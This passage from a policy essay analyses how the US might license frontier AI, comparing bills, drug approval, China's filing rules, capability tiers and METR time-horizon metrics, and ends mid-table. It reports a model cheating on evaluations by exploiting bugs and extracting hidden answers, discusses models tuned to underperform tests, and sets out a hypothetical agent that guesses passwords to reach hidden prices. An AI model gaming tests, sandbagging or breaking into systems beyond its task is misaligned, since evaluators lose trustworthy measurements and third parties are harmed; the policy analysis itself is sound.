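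| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk; details unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Training at or above 10²⁵ operations | New federal department | Safety rules still to be written | No new training or release |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Very large models from the biggest developers | Federal judge in D.C., if Commerce asks | Same harm figures as the FRONTIER Act, with fewer causes | Release |
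| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Covered foundation models, new or substantially modified | NSA | Carry out the NSA's recommendations | Release once the deadline passes |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frontier models | Federal government; official not yet named | Serious and immediate danger | Release |

### What drug approval shows

Drug law has had more than one default. Under the 1938 law that followed the Massengill poisonings, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after it applied if the FDA had not objected. The American AI Security Act has much the same design.

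In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell a sedative called thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the FDA's 60 days to block the drug started again. She was still doing this late in 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children around the world but very few in the United States, where Merrell had only given samples to doctors. In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug and to provide evidence that it worked.

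This is the best-known success of American drug review, though it happened under the older default. It shows that somebody should review a product before the public gets it, and how much the older default relied on one stubborn official restarting the review period.

Waiting for approval also does harm, and economists have argued for fifty years about how much. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics answered that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962 and also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Neither side could settle the matter, because it is hard to count the patients who die waiting for a drug or those whom a bad drug would have killed.

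Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis of the fee laws, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data. If both findings hold, hiring more reviewers improves the approval process, but rushing them to meet deadlines lets through more unsafe drugs.

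A regulator that approves AI models before release would also need the power to block them afterwards, because a product can prove dangerous after it is approved. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether any of this applies to AI. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. The combination matters because a company has little reason to pay for a trial that might ruin its product's prospects, unless it cannot sell the product without one. By this definition, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the experiments but not the license.

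Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI. Even if Porter's developer never retrained the model, the freight company could change the agent's tools and permissions at any time. Drug reviewers can use trials to estimate the odds of a side effect, but nobody has comparable estimates for the worst AI harms. Risks may also spread from one system to another, and responsibility for them is divided among several companies. Carpenter and Ezell still expect that better testing, and experience with lighter kinds of regulation, could make approval more workable.

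### A worked example

The choice between the rules can be written as a comparison of costs. Call the chance that a model is dangerous *p*, and the harm it would do if nobody intervened *H*. A review before release averts a share *s* of that harm, and a later block averts a share *b*. Review delays the model by *T* months, at a cost of *D* per month. Sometimes the regulator refuses a safe model, at a rate *f*, and each such mistake costs *L*. Approval is the better rule when

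p(s − b)H > TD + (1 − p)fL

The left side is the average extra harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the cost of waiting and of mistaken refusals. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and the harm would be $100 billion. Review prevents 60% of the harm, compared with 30% for a later block. Review takes two months at a cost of $0.1 billion a month, and the regulator refuses 5% of safe models, at a loss of $2 billion each.

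The left side is 0.01 × 0.3 × 100, or $0.30 billion. The right side is 0.2 for the delay plus 0.99 × 0.05 × 2 for the refusals, also about $0.30 billion. The two rules are about equally good, and changing one input is enough to make one better than the other.

| Single change | Gain from approval ($bn) | Cost of approval ($bn) | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | About equal |
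| Chance of danger rises to 2% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Approval |
| A later block averts nothing | 0.60 | 0.30 | Approval |
| A later block averts 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Blocking |
| Review takes six months | 0.30 | 0.70 | Blocking |
| Regulator refuses 20% of safe models | 0.30 | 0.60 | Blocking |
| Harm falls to $1 billion | 0.003 | 0.30 | Blocking |

If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, the figure in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, approval would be worth the delay only if the model had at least a 75% chance of being dangerous. The case for approval therefore depends on harms that are far larger than the ones that trigger those bills and hard to stop once they begin. Porter's developer can obey an order within hours if it keeps the weights on its own servers, so *b* may be high in that case. An order does very little about the copies if the developer has already published the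 weights.

Suppose the law treats silence as approval and the agency misses its two-month deadline for half the models. For those models, the public is no better protected than under a blocking power, so the gain falls to $0.15 billion. There are fewer mistaken refusals, but the cost is still about $0.25 billion. An overworked agency with automatic approval can therefore be worse than no review, because every model is delayed but only some are examined.

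The formula treats a mistaken refusal as final, although a developer could usually fix the problem and apply again. It also assumes that a regulator with a blocking power never blocks a safe model. Correcting either assumption would strengthen the case for approval before release. But unless *D* includes them, the formula omits the benefits a delayed model might have for people other than its customers, and counting those would strengthen the case for a blocking power.

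People who disagree about licensing mostly disagree about *p* and *H*, which a legislature cannot settle by voting. It has much more control over *T* and *f*, which depend on how many competent reviewers it funds.

### China's filing system

China has had something close to approval before release since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilizing people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to clear them before they open to the public, so the filing works as a license. Baidu limited its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, when the first group of companies got clearance. The measures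 set no deadline for the regulator's answer, so a company may have to wait indefinitely.

Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Chinese system has pass marks. Under a technical standard from early 2024, a provider writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The second test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

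The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. So a government can run an approval system for generative AI without closing its market. It is harder to know how many applicants gave up or waited for months, because the count includes only registered services.

The Chinese rules have limited value as a model for licensing autonomous systems. The tests mostly cover what a model writes, including whether the text is politically acceptable, so an agent could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A freight company in Shanghai could build its own Porter and give it access to the company bank account without filing anything.

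## Which systems need a license

A license for autonomous general-purpose AI needs a boundary based on what a system can do, rather than on whether the public can use it, as in China's rules. The boundary has to exclude spam filters, translation apps and most other software. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helps run the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed such a boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that nobody should build the most powerful systems until people know how to control them.

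### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre assigns an AI system to a tier from 0 to 3 according to how many of three properties it is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily get it to do so. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks. Systems that exceed a cap on computation are in tier 4.

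| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| 2 | Strong in two | Developer registers with its national authority | National authorities approve independent audits and a safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
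| 3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, an off switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second when running | No training until countries agree to lift the cap | No deployment until countries agree to lift the cap |

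Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that no AI system had yet used 10²⁷ operations in training. He estimates that the limit on running speed is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working as a single system.

Tier 2 also involves a license, since an authority could refuse a tier 2 system. A legislature that wanted to license only the top tier (systems strong in all three properties) could keep Aguirre's rules for tier 3 and reduce tier 2 to registration.

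Aguirre proposes the tiers mainly because he thinks people are so effective as a result of combining the three properties. A machine that also combined them could replace people wholesale and might escape their control, while a system that lacks one is easier to manage. He also hopes the tiers would change what companies build. A developer could avoid the tier 3 rules by leaving out autonomy and selling a tool, and Aguirre thinks such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI.

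The scheme can place dangerous specialized systems in too low a tier. Aguirre admits in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, so counting properties is not enough. Counting also groups together systems that few regulators would want to treat the same way. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, as both general and intelligent, which makes it tier 2. An earlier version of the scheme, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), also puts OpenAI's o3, a model that could answer doctoral-level science questions, in tier 2.

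Aguirre concedes that pushing one of the three properties hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, few models will remain in tier 2 as they improve, and the top tier will contain most of the leading general-purpose models instead of a few unusual ones.

Developers may also find the tier 3 requirements impossible to meet. The institute's version required a mathematical proof that the system will stay controllable and never resist being turned off. A month later Aguirre asked for a safety case instead, but he still wanted a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He notes that formal proofs so far work only for quite short programs and simple properties. If nobody can meet the requirements, the license amounts to a ban. Aguirre would probably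 not mind that, but a legislature that wants some of these systems on the market would have to set weaker requirements.

### Turning the properties into measurements

Aguirre explains "strong" mostly with examples, counting trading bots as autonomous but not GPT-4 or image classifiers. That is enough for an essay, but a developer whose model the agency refused to license would challenge the word in court, so the regulator needs tests that two examiners would score the same way.

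A test of autonomy could start with the length of task that a system finishes unaided. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes the best-known figure of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the "50% time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them. It runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

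Suppose a statute treated any system with a time horizon over eight hours, about one working day, as strongly autonomous. The estimates below are METR's, as reported in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Over eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 3 hours | No |
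| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 | Probably |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating | Yes, though METR trusts neither figure |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. A regulator could therefore use these measurements to distinguish GPT-5 from Mythos Preview, but not Mythos Preview from a model ten times as capable. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help, but in the full title of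 METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The figure also depends on the choice of tasks. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, and the estimate rose to 3 hours and 34 minutes. Under a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have become strongly autonomous even though the model had not changed. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to different tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 38 hours instead of 12. The statistical analysis also affects the figure. In March, METR (2026) cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it corrected a modeling mistake. A law would have to specify the tasks and the method as well as the number of hours.

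It would also have to make clear what the hours mean. A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can manage. METR stresses that it is not how long the agent can work on its own, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

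Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. At those rates, the agents would fail the eight-hour test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from similar data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do now. He may be right about office work, but a regulator worried about hacking should still care about the tidy tasks, because breaking into a computer is often one of them. It has a clear goal, and the agent can tell at once whether it has succeeded.

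In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar that shows nothing about reliability. That objection matters a great deal to a freight company, which would not keep an agent that booked the wrong truck half the time. It matters less to an agency deciding which systems need a license, because an agent that can rob a bank on half of its attempts is dangerous enough to need one.

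Autonomy also depends on what people allow a system to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who only watches, and proposes certificates that would record an agent's level. A regulator could ask whether Porter can spend money, run code, open accounts or write to strangers, and how much it can do before a person has to approve. An inspector could read most of this from the agent's settings in an hour, but the freight company could change them in a minute.

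The regulator could measure generality by testing a system in, say, twenty fields, keeping some of the tests secret, and counting the fields in which it does useful work. The same tests could measure intelligence if the regulator set the pass mark at the level of a human expert. METR's time horizon cannot replace these tests, because it is based mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Someone would still have to decide which twenty fields to test and whether passing in twelve of them counts as broad.

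### Three systems

AlphaFold is easy to classify. It predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence. It is not autonomous, because it does not act on the world, and it is not general, because it does only one job. It does that job better than any human, so it is strong in intelligence and belongs in tier 1. Its developer would not need permission to train it. Aguirre notes that it used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so a regulator who looked only at computation would have missed it. The only open question is whether protein science should get the same exception as virology.

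A chatbot without tools is harder to place because its autonomy depends on the definition used. It is plainly general, but Aguirre does not count GPT-4 as strong in intelligence, so a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 would be tier 1, while one that ran on o3 or anything better would be at least tier 2. As sold, the chatbot can only write, but any programmer with API access to the model can connect it to a browser. The institute's February 2025 definition covered systems that are "able to perform" tasks of many steps, and in March Aguirre added "or can easily be made to perform." The same chatbot could therefore be tier 2 under the February definition and tier 3 under the March one.

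Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, although the volunteers behind Auto-GPT had connected it to the internet two years earlier. He must therefore mean that a strongly autonomous system has to use its tools well, as well as have them. GPT-4 could not do much with its tools because its time horizon was only about four minutes. A chatbot that ran on Mythos Preview could do much more, so it might count as strongly autonomous.

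The last system is an agent with a browser, the ability to run code, and a payment card. It is general and seems to be autonomous, though whether it is autonomous depends on what counts as "significant" human oversight. If a clerk has to approve each payment, the company has some control over the agent when the clerk reads the invoices, but very little when the clerk approves 300 payments a day without reading them.

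A developer and a regulator could also disagree about whether the agent is strong in intelligence, because today's models are uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models in November to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The same month, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The developer could cite the useless evaluations and ask for tier 2, while the regulator could cite the reported proof and insist on tier 3. If the system can spend money and run code, the regulator has the better case, because an agent can do serious harm without being good at everything.

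| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Chatbot without tools, on an expert-level model | No as sold; yes if adding tools counts as easy | Yes | Yes | 2 or 3 |
| Agent with browser, code and payments, on the same model | Yes, unless a person really checks its work | Yes | Probably | 3 |

Aguirre's tier 3 also has a timing problem. The developer needs approval before training, but the agent gets its payment card long afterward, often from someone else. The regulator would therefore have to classify the system by predicting what access it will later be given.

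### When somebody adds tools later

Suppose the regulator puts a chatbot in tier 2, and a month later the freight company connects it to a browser and a bank account. The weights haven't changed, but the system now belongs in tier 3.

One remedy is for the regulator to test each model with the best tools an outsider could plausibly attach and, from the start, assign it the highest tier it reaches. Aguirre leans this way. He would accept a system as "passive" only if it stayed passive under modest modification, and he would assume that somebody will remove any guardrail that can be removed from a widely available model.

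The drawback is that the top tier would be much larger. Almost any strong general model becomes an agent once it has tools, so a hospital that only wants a chatbot to summarize notes would have to wait for a tier 3 license and help pay for it. The regulator would also have to guess which tools people will invent. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress comes from things like code interpreters and the software around a model, and less from the model itself. If he is right, a model's highest reachable configuration could rise a lot in the year after its test.

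A cheaper version would test every model with a fixed set of tools, perhaps a browser, a code runner and a payment account, and repeat the test when better tools appeared. Developers would know what to expect, but the regulator would miss whatever a clever outsider did between tests. Neither version settles what the freight company should have to do when it gives a model access to the bank account.

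### When a developer aims below the line

Developers currently want high scores. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, all on publicly known topics, so a company could tune its model to them, even by accident. A license threshold would give companies a reason to seek low scores instead. A developer whose model scored nine hours could get it under an eight-hour threshold by giving it clumsy tools, limiting how much text it may produce on each task, or training it to give up early.

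METR tries to prevent some of this by choosing the tools itself and checking that the model had enough room to work. But outside evaluators like METR get only the access that company policy allows, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days.

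A model can also distort its test result by cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR believes that the prompts used in a test can also affect how much a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall far below or far above a 24-hour threshold, depending on how the examiner scored the cheating.

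Legislators could reduce the incentive for this by starting with computation, which is much harder to fake because it takes large numbers of chips. Aguirre proposes a similar rule for liability. He would set the threshold at least ten times below his caps, which puts it at 10²⁶ operations in training at most, the same figure as in the 2025 Senate bill. Adapted to licensing, the rule would have three steps.

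1. The developer reports how much computation it used. If the total is below the threshold, a credible estimate is enough and the developer owes nothing more.
2. If the total is above the threshold, the law presumes that the system belongs in the top tier.
3. The developer can rebut the presumption with a safety case showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive, which an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve.

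When a larger model helps train a smaller one, Aguirre would also count the larger model's computation toward the smaller model's total, so that a developer could not avoid the license by copying the larger model's abilities into the smaller one.

The presumption catches some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. A company that trained a very large weather model would have to pay for a safety case showing that the model only forecasts weather, while a small model with expertise in virology would be cleared on the basis of an estimate. A developer could also game the rebuttal to some extent, because it would again choose the evidence that its system is passive. However, it would bear the burden of proof, and the regulator could reject the rebuttal if the evidence was unconvincing.

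### When the threshold gets old

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. On March 5, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. If a specialist's forecast can become outdated in seven weeks, a numerical threshold in a statute is likely to become outdated too.

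*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America gives a more recent pace of four months. If Congress sets an eight-hour threshold when the best model has a one-hour horizon, the best model will reach it in a year at the four-month pace. Cheaper models will follow, and the agency will soon be licensing products that everybody uses. This is a mistake only if those products have become less dangerous. Wide use alone does not make an eight-hour agent safe, though it may be safer once banks have improved their defenses against it.

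A fixed computation threshold covers fewer capable systems as algorithms become more efficient. Aguirre cites a study in which image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If leading models improved at that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two and a half years, and systems with that ability would no longer meet the threshold. Aguirre accepts that a limit on computation would not be useful for very long in that case.

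The usual remedy is to revise the thresholds periodically. Aguirre would have an international agency lower his cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could show that their systems were safe. But an annual review is slow when time horizons double every four months, because they would grow eightfold between reviews. More frequent reviews would make it hard for companies to plan. A developer could begin a training run that needed no license and learn before it ended that the finished model would need one. Congress could avoid this by applying the threshold in force when training began, but a company that expected a stricter one would then have good reason to start early. Each review would also give the industry another chance to lobby for a higher threshold, so it matters a good deal who can change it.

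## Who holds the license: developer, model or agent operator

Once Congress has a threshold, it still has to decide whether to license the developer, the model, or the agent operator, which in Porter's case is the freight company. Each choice has a precedent in older industries.

| License | What the agency examines | What the holder may do | Main gap | Closest analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company's security, management and competence | Train and release models under its own controls | Companies too small to need a license | Bank charter |
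| Model | One system's abilities and safeguards | Release that system | Changes made after approval | Aircraft type certificate |
| Agent operator | The agent's permissions and the people who supervise it | Run agents within stated limits | Faults that training built into the model | Pilot's license |

### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for regulating the company, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They compare banks with drug makers. Once a drug has shipped, its maker can do little to make it more dangerous, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. They think a large AI developer is more like the bank, because a widely used system constantly faces new kinds of attack and somebody has to keep watching it.

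Some of the dangers they describe do not come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a training method that the company guarded badly, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. An inspector who tested only finished models would find neither problem.

One sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Its drafters estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems, few enough that an agency could get to know them all well. A developer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but that would be hard to hide in such a small industry. Bank regulators already deal with this tactic by asking which companies are under common control.

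A more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may become cheaper to develop. If a company spending $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they do not have "any very good answer" for systems behind the frontier.

They argue about whom to regulate but don't endorse a license or any of the other rules they consider. Those rules range from public disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants, with operating licenses and constant inspections. The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, is near the mild end of that range. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a framework covering, among other things, the security of their model weights and the models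 they use internally. This would become a developer license only if an agency could reject a company's framework and stop the company from training models until it wrote a better one.

An agency might rarely dare to refuse a developer a license. Doing so may cut off a service to all the developer's customers, who will complain to the agency, whereas refusing one model removes only a single product. Bank regulators have the same difficulty with very large banks.

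### Jayapal's National AI Charter Act

The charter framework that Representative Jayapal published on October 1, 2026, is the clearest American proposal for a developer license. Every AI company would need a charter. Congress would issue charters to companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would issue them to the rest. The government would shut down companies that refused the terms or endangered the public, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2026).

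Companies would need new approval every 10 years. Broadband Breakfast reports that charter fees would fund the authority. Executives would certify their company's compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board.

High-risk systems would need separate approval. To get it, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government facility, and federal inspectors could later order an emergency shutdown. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal proposes banning companies from deploying models with catastrophic risks, including "any scenario where AI could escape human control." Taken literally, this would rule out almost any capable agent, since nobody can exclude every such scenario.

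Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company". Porter's developer is surely one. The freight company runs an AI agent but sells transport, so Congress could reasonably include it or leave it out. The framework also does not specify how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. One restriction would allow a company to own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Amazon rents out computing and develops its own Nova models, so it would presumably have to give up one of the two businesses.

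Many of the conditions have little to do with whether a model is safe. Companies would have to recognize unions, give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and stay out of search, social media, retail and banking. Jayapal argues that market concentration and surveillance are a shared cause of AI's various harms. If she is right, it makes sense to address those harms together, but the government could then deny a license to a safe developer over a labor dispute.

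Approval by Congress adds another risk, because a member can vote against a company for any reason, while an agency has to apply a standard and explain its decision. In 1811 Congress declined to renew the charter of the First Bank of the United States, by one vote in the House and the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. Ten years is also a long time between renewals in this industry, since ChatGPT was less than four years old when Jayapal published her framework.

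### Licensing the model

A model license works like the approval of an aircraft type. The agency tests one system, and the developer may then release only that system. The agency can refuse a dangerous product without closing the company that made it, which makes the power to refuse easier to use.

This works for planes because an airline that buys a certified jet gets the design that the examiners saw. A major change to that design needs further approval, which the FAA calls a supplemental type certificate. Such changes take months of engineering, and an inspector can examine the result in person.

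Models are easy to change. A firm can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, sometimes in an afternoon. It can also merge two licensed models by combining their weights, which can produce a third that nobody has examined. Developers also replace their own models quickly. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in about seven months.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a statute can define a new model well. If every small adjustment counts, developers will have to file reports constantly. If only large ones count, somebody has to specify which technical features make a change large, and nobody knows for certain which features cause the danger. They suggest that developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything they train, store or deploy, and report any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. Nobody would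 then have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

That solution works well for disclosure but less well for licensing. A company can report on everything it owns without dividing it into models, but an agency approving a release has to specify what the company may release.

Testing models one at a time also misses dangers that arise when they work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a powerful agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous together. Similarly, a developer might run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which took enough computation to need a license.

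### Licensing the agent operator

The freight company decides which tools and accounts Porter can use. Before granting an operator license, an agency would ask what the agent has access to, who watches it, and how quickly that person can stop it. Pilots also have to show that they can control a machine somebody else designed, but a pilot flies one plane at a time, while an operator may run a thousand agents overnight with nobody on duty.

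To enforce such a license, the agency would have to know whose agent did what. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and his co-authors, proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The ID would work like one for a Boeing 747, which can identify a single plane and also lead to information about others of its class. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an ID could also help someone stop only the agent causing trouble, much as an operating system can restrict one program without shutting down the computer.

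IDs work only if agents show them. A service built only for agents could turn away any visitor without an ID, but an ordinary website that did this would also turn away people and older software. An agent breaking into a computer is unlikely to identify itself. Attackers could also use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for a tiered registry of agents, modeled on corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its level of autonomy, and would give the deployer certain legal protections in return. Deployers would register to get these benefits, whereas a license would be compulsory.

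Two bills introduced in 2026 would move partway toward licensing. Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act, from September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding every agent on an organization's network, verifying who built and operates it, and cutting off its access, according to Rep. Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

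Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, is closer to an operator license. It would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers to give people's AI agents access through a special interface. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), would require anyone who provides an agent, including people who run one only for themselves, to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent could use that interface. Agents would have to keep real-time records and act with ordinary care, and could not pass a user's authority to another company's AI without the user's express permission. The FTC could deregister a provider whose agents broke these rules.

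The first check under the draft bill might be weak. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register, and the FTC or a certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The bill also deals mainly with shopping and similar errands. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that work through a user's own browser and does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. An agent that hacked into a platform would not have used the special interface, so losing access to that interface would be a small punishment.

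Europe's AI Act already imposes duties on firms that deploy high-risk systems, mainly to follow the instructions for use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that these firms do not have to anticipate new malicious uses, such as someone hijacking an agent and using it beyond its intended purpose.

An operator license is also inherently limited because the freight company, however carefully it supervises Porter, has little chance of noticing if training has made the model deceptive. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point against all rules aimed at users, and they also worry about the cost. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required many businesses to write impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. They think it could have covered a firm that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An operator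 license with an equally loose definition would discourage many harmless uses.

### One break-in, three firms

Suppose Porter's developer has a license for its model, which refused to break into computers in nearly all of the agency's tests. A small software firm wants a booking agent that does not give up, so it pays to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers with thousands of examples of agents that kept trying until they got a truck. The freight company uses the result as Porter, lets it write and run programs, and tells it to ship a load to Chicago for less than $900. One carrier keeps its best rates behind a login page. Porter writes a program that guesses passwords, gets in, and reads the prices the carrier charges other customers.

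The carrier would first have to find out whose agent it was. Its records might show only a rented server's internet address, which may not identify a particular agent. If the carrier did trace Porter, its case under existing law would be uncertain. The main federal computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and nobody at the three firms intended that. The carrier could sue for negligence, or argue that the freight company is responsible for what its agent did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that US agency law was developed for human representatives and applies to AI agents only by analogy, and that the scope of an agent's authority depends heavily on the facts. A court would have to decide whether an order to find a low price covered what Porter did.

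If Congress licensed only large developers, neither the software firm nor the freight company would need a license. The developer would be in breach if its license required it to screen what customers fine-tune or to watch for attacks. A requirement to watch for attacks could have prevented the break-in, because the model wrote the password-guessing program on the developer's servers, where the developer might have caught it.

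If Congress licensed models, the developer would have done nothing wrong, since the agency had approved the model it released. The software firm would be in breach if the law treated its fine-tuned version as a new model that needed its own approval. Otherwise, no firm would have broken the licensing rules. A second examination would probably have found the problem if the examiners had let the model run programs and put a locked page in its way.

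If the freight company held an operator license that required a person to approve any program Porter wrote, the company would be in breach. This requirement is the simplest way to prevent the break-in. Porter could still have typed in a few guesses without a program, but it could not have tried thousands.

| License | Firm in breach | What it did wrong | Could the license have prevented the break-in? |
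|---|---|---|---|
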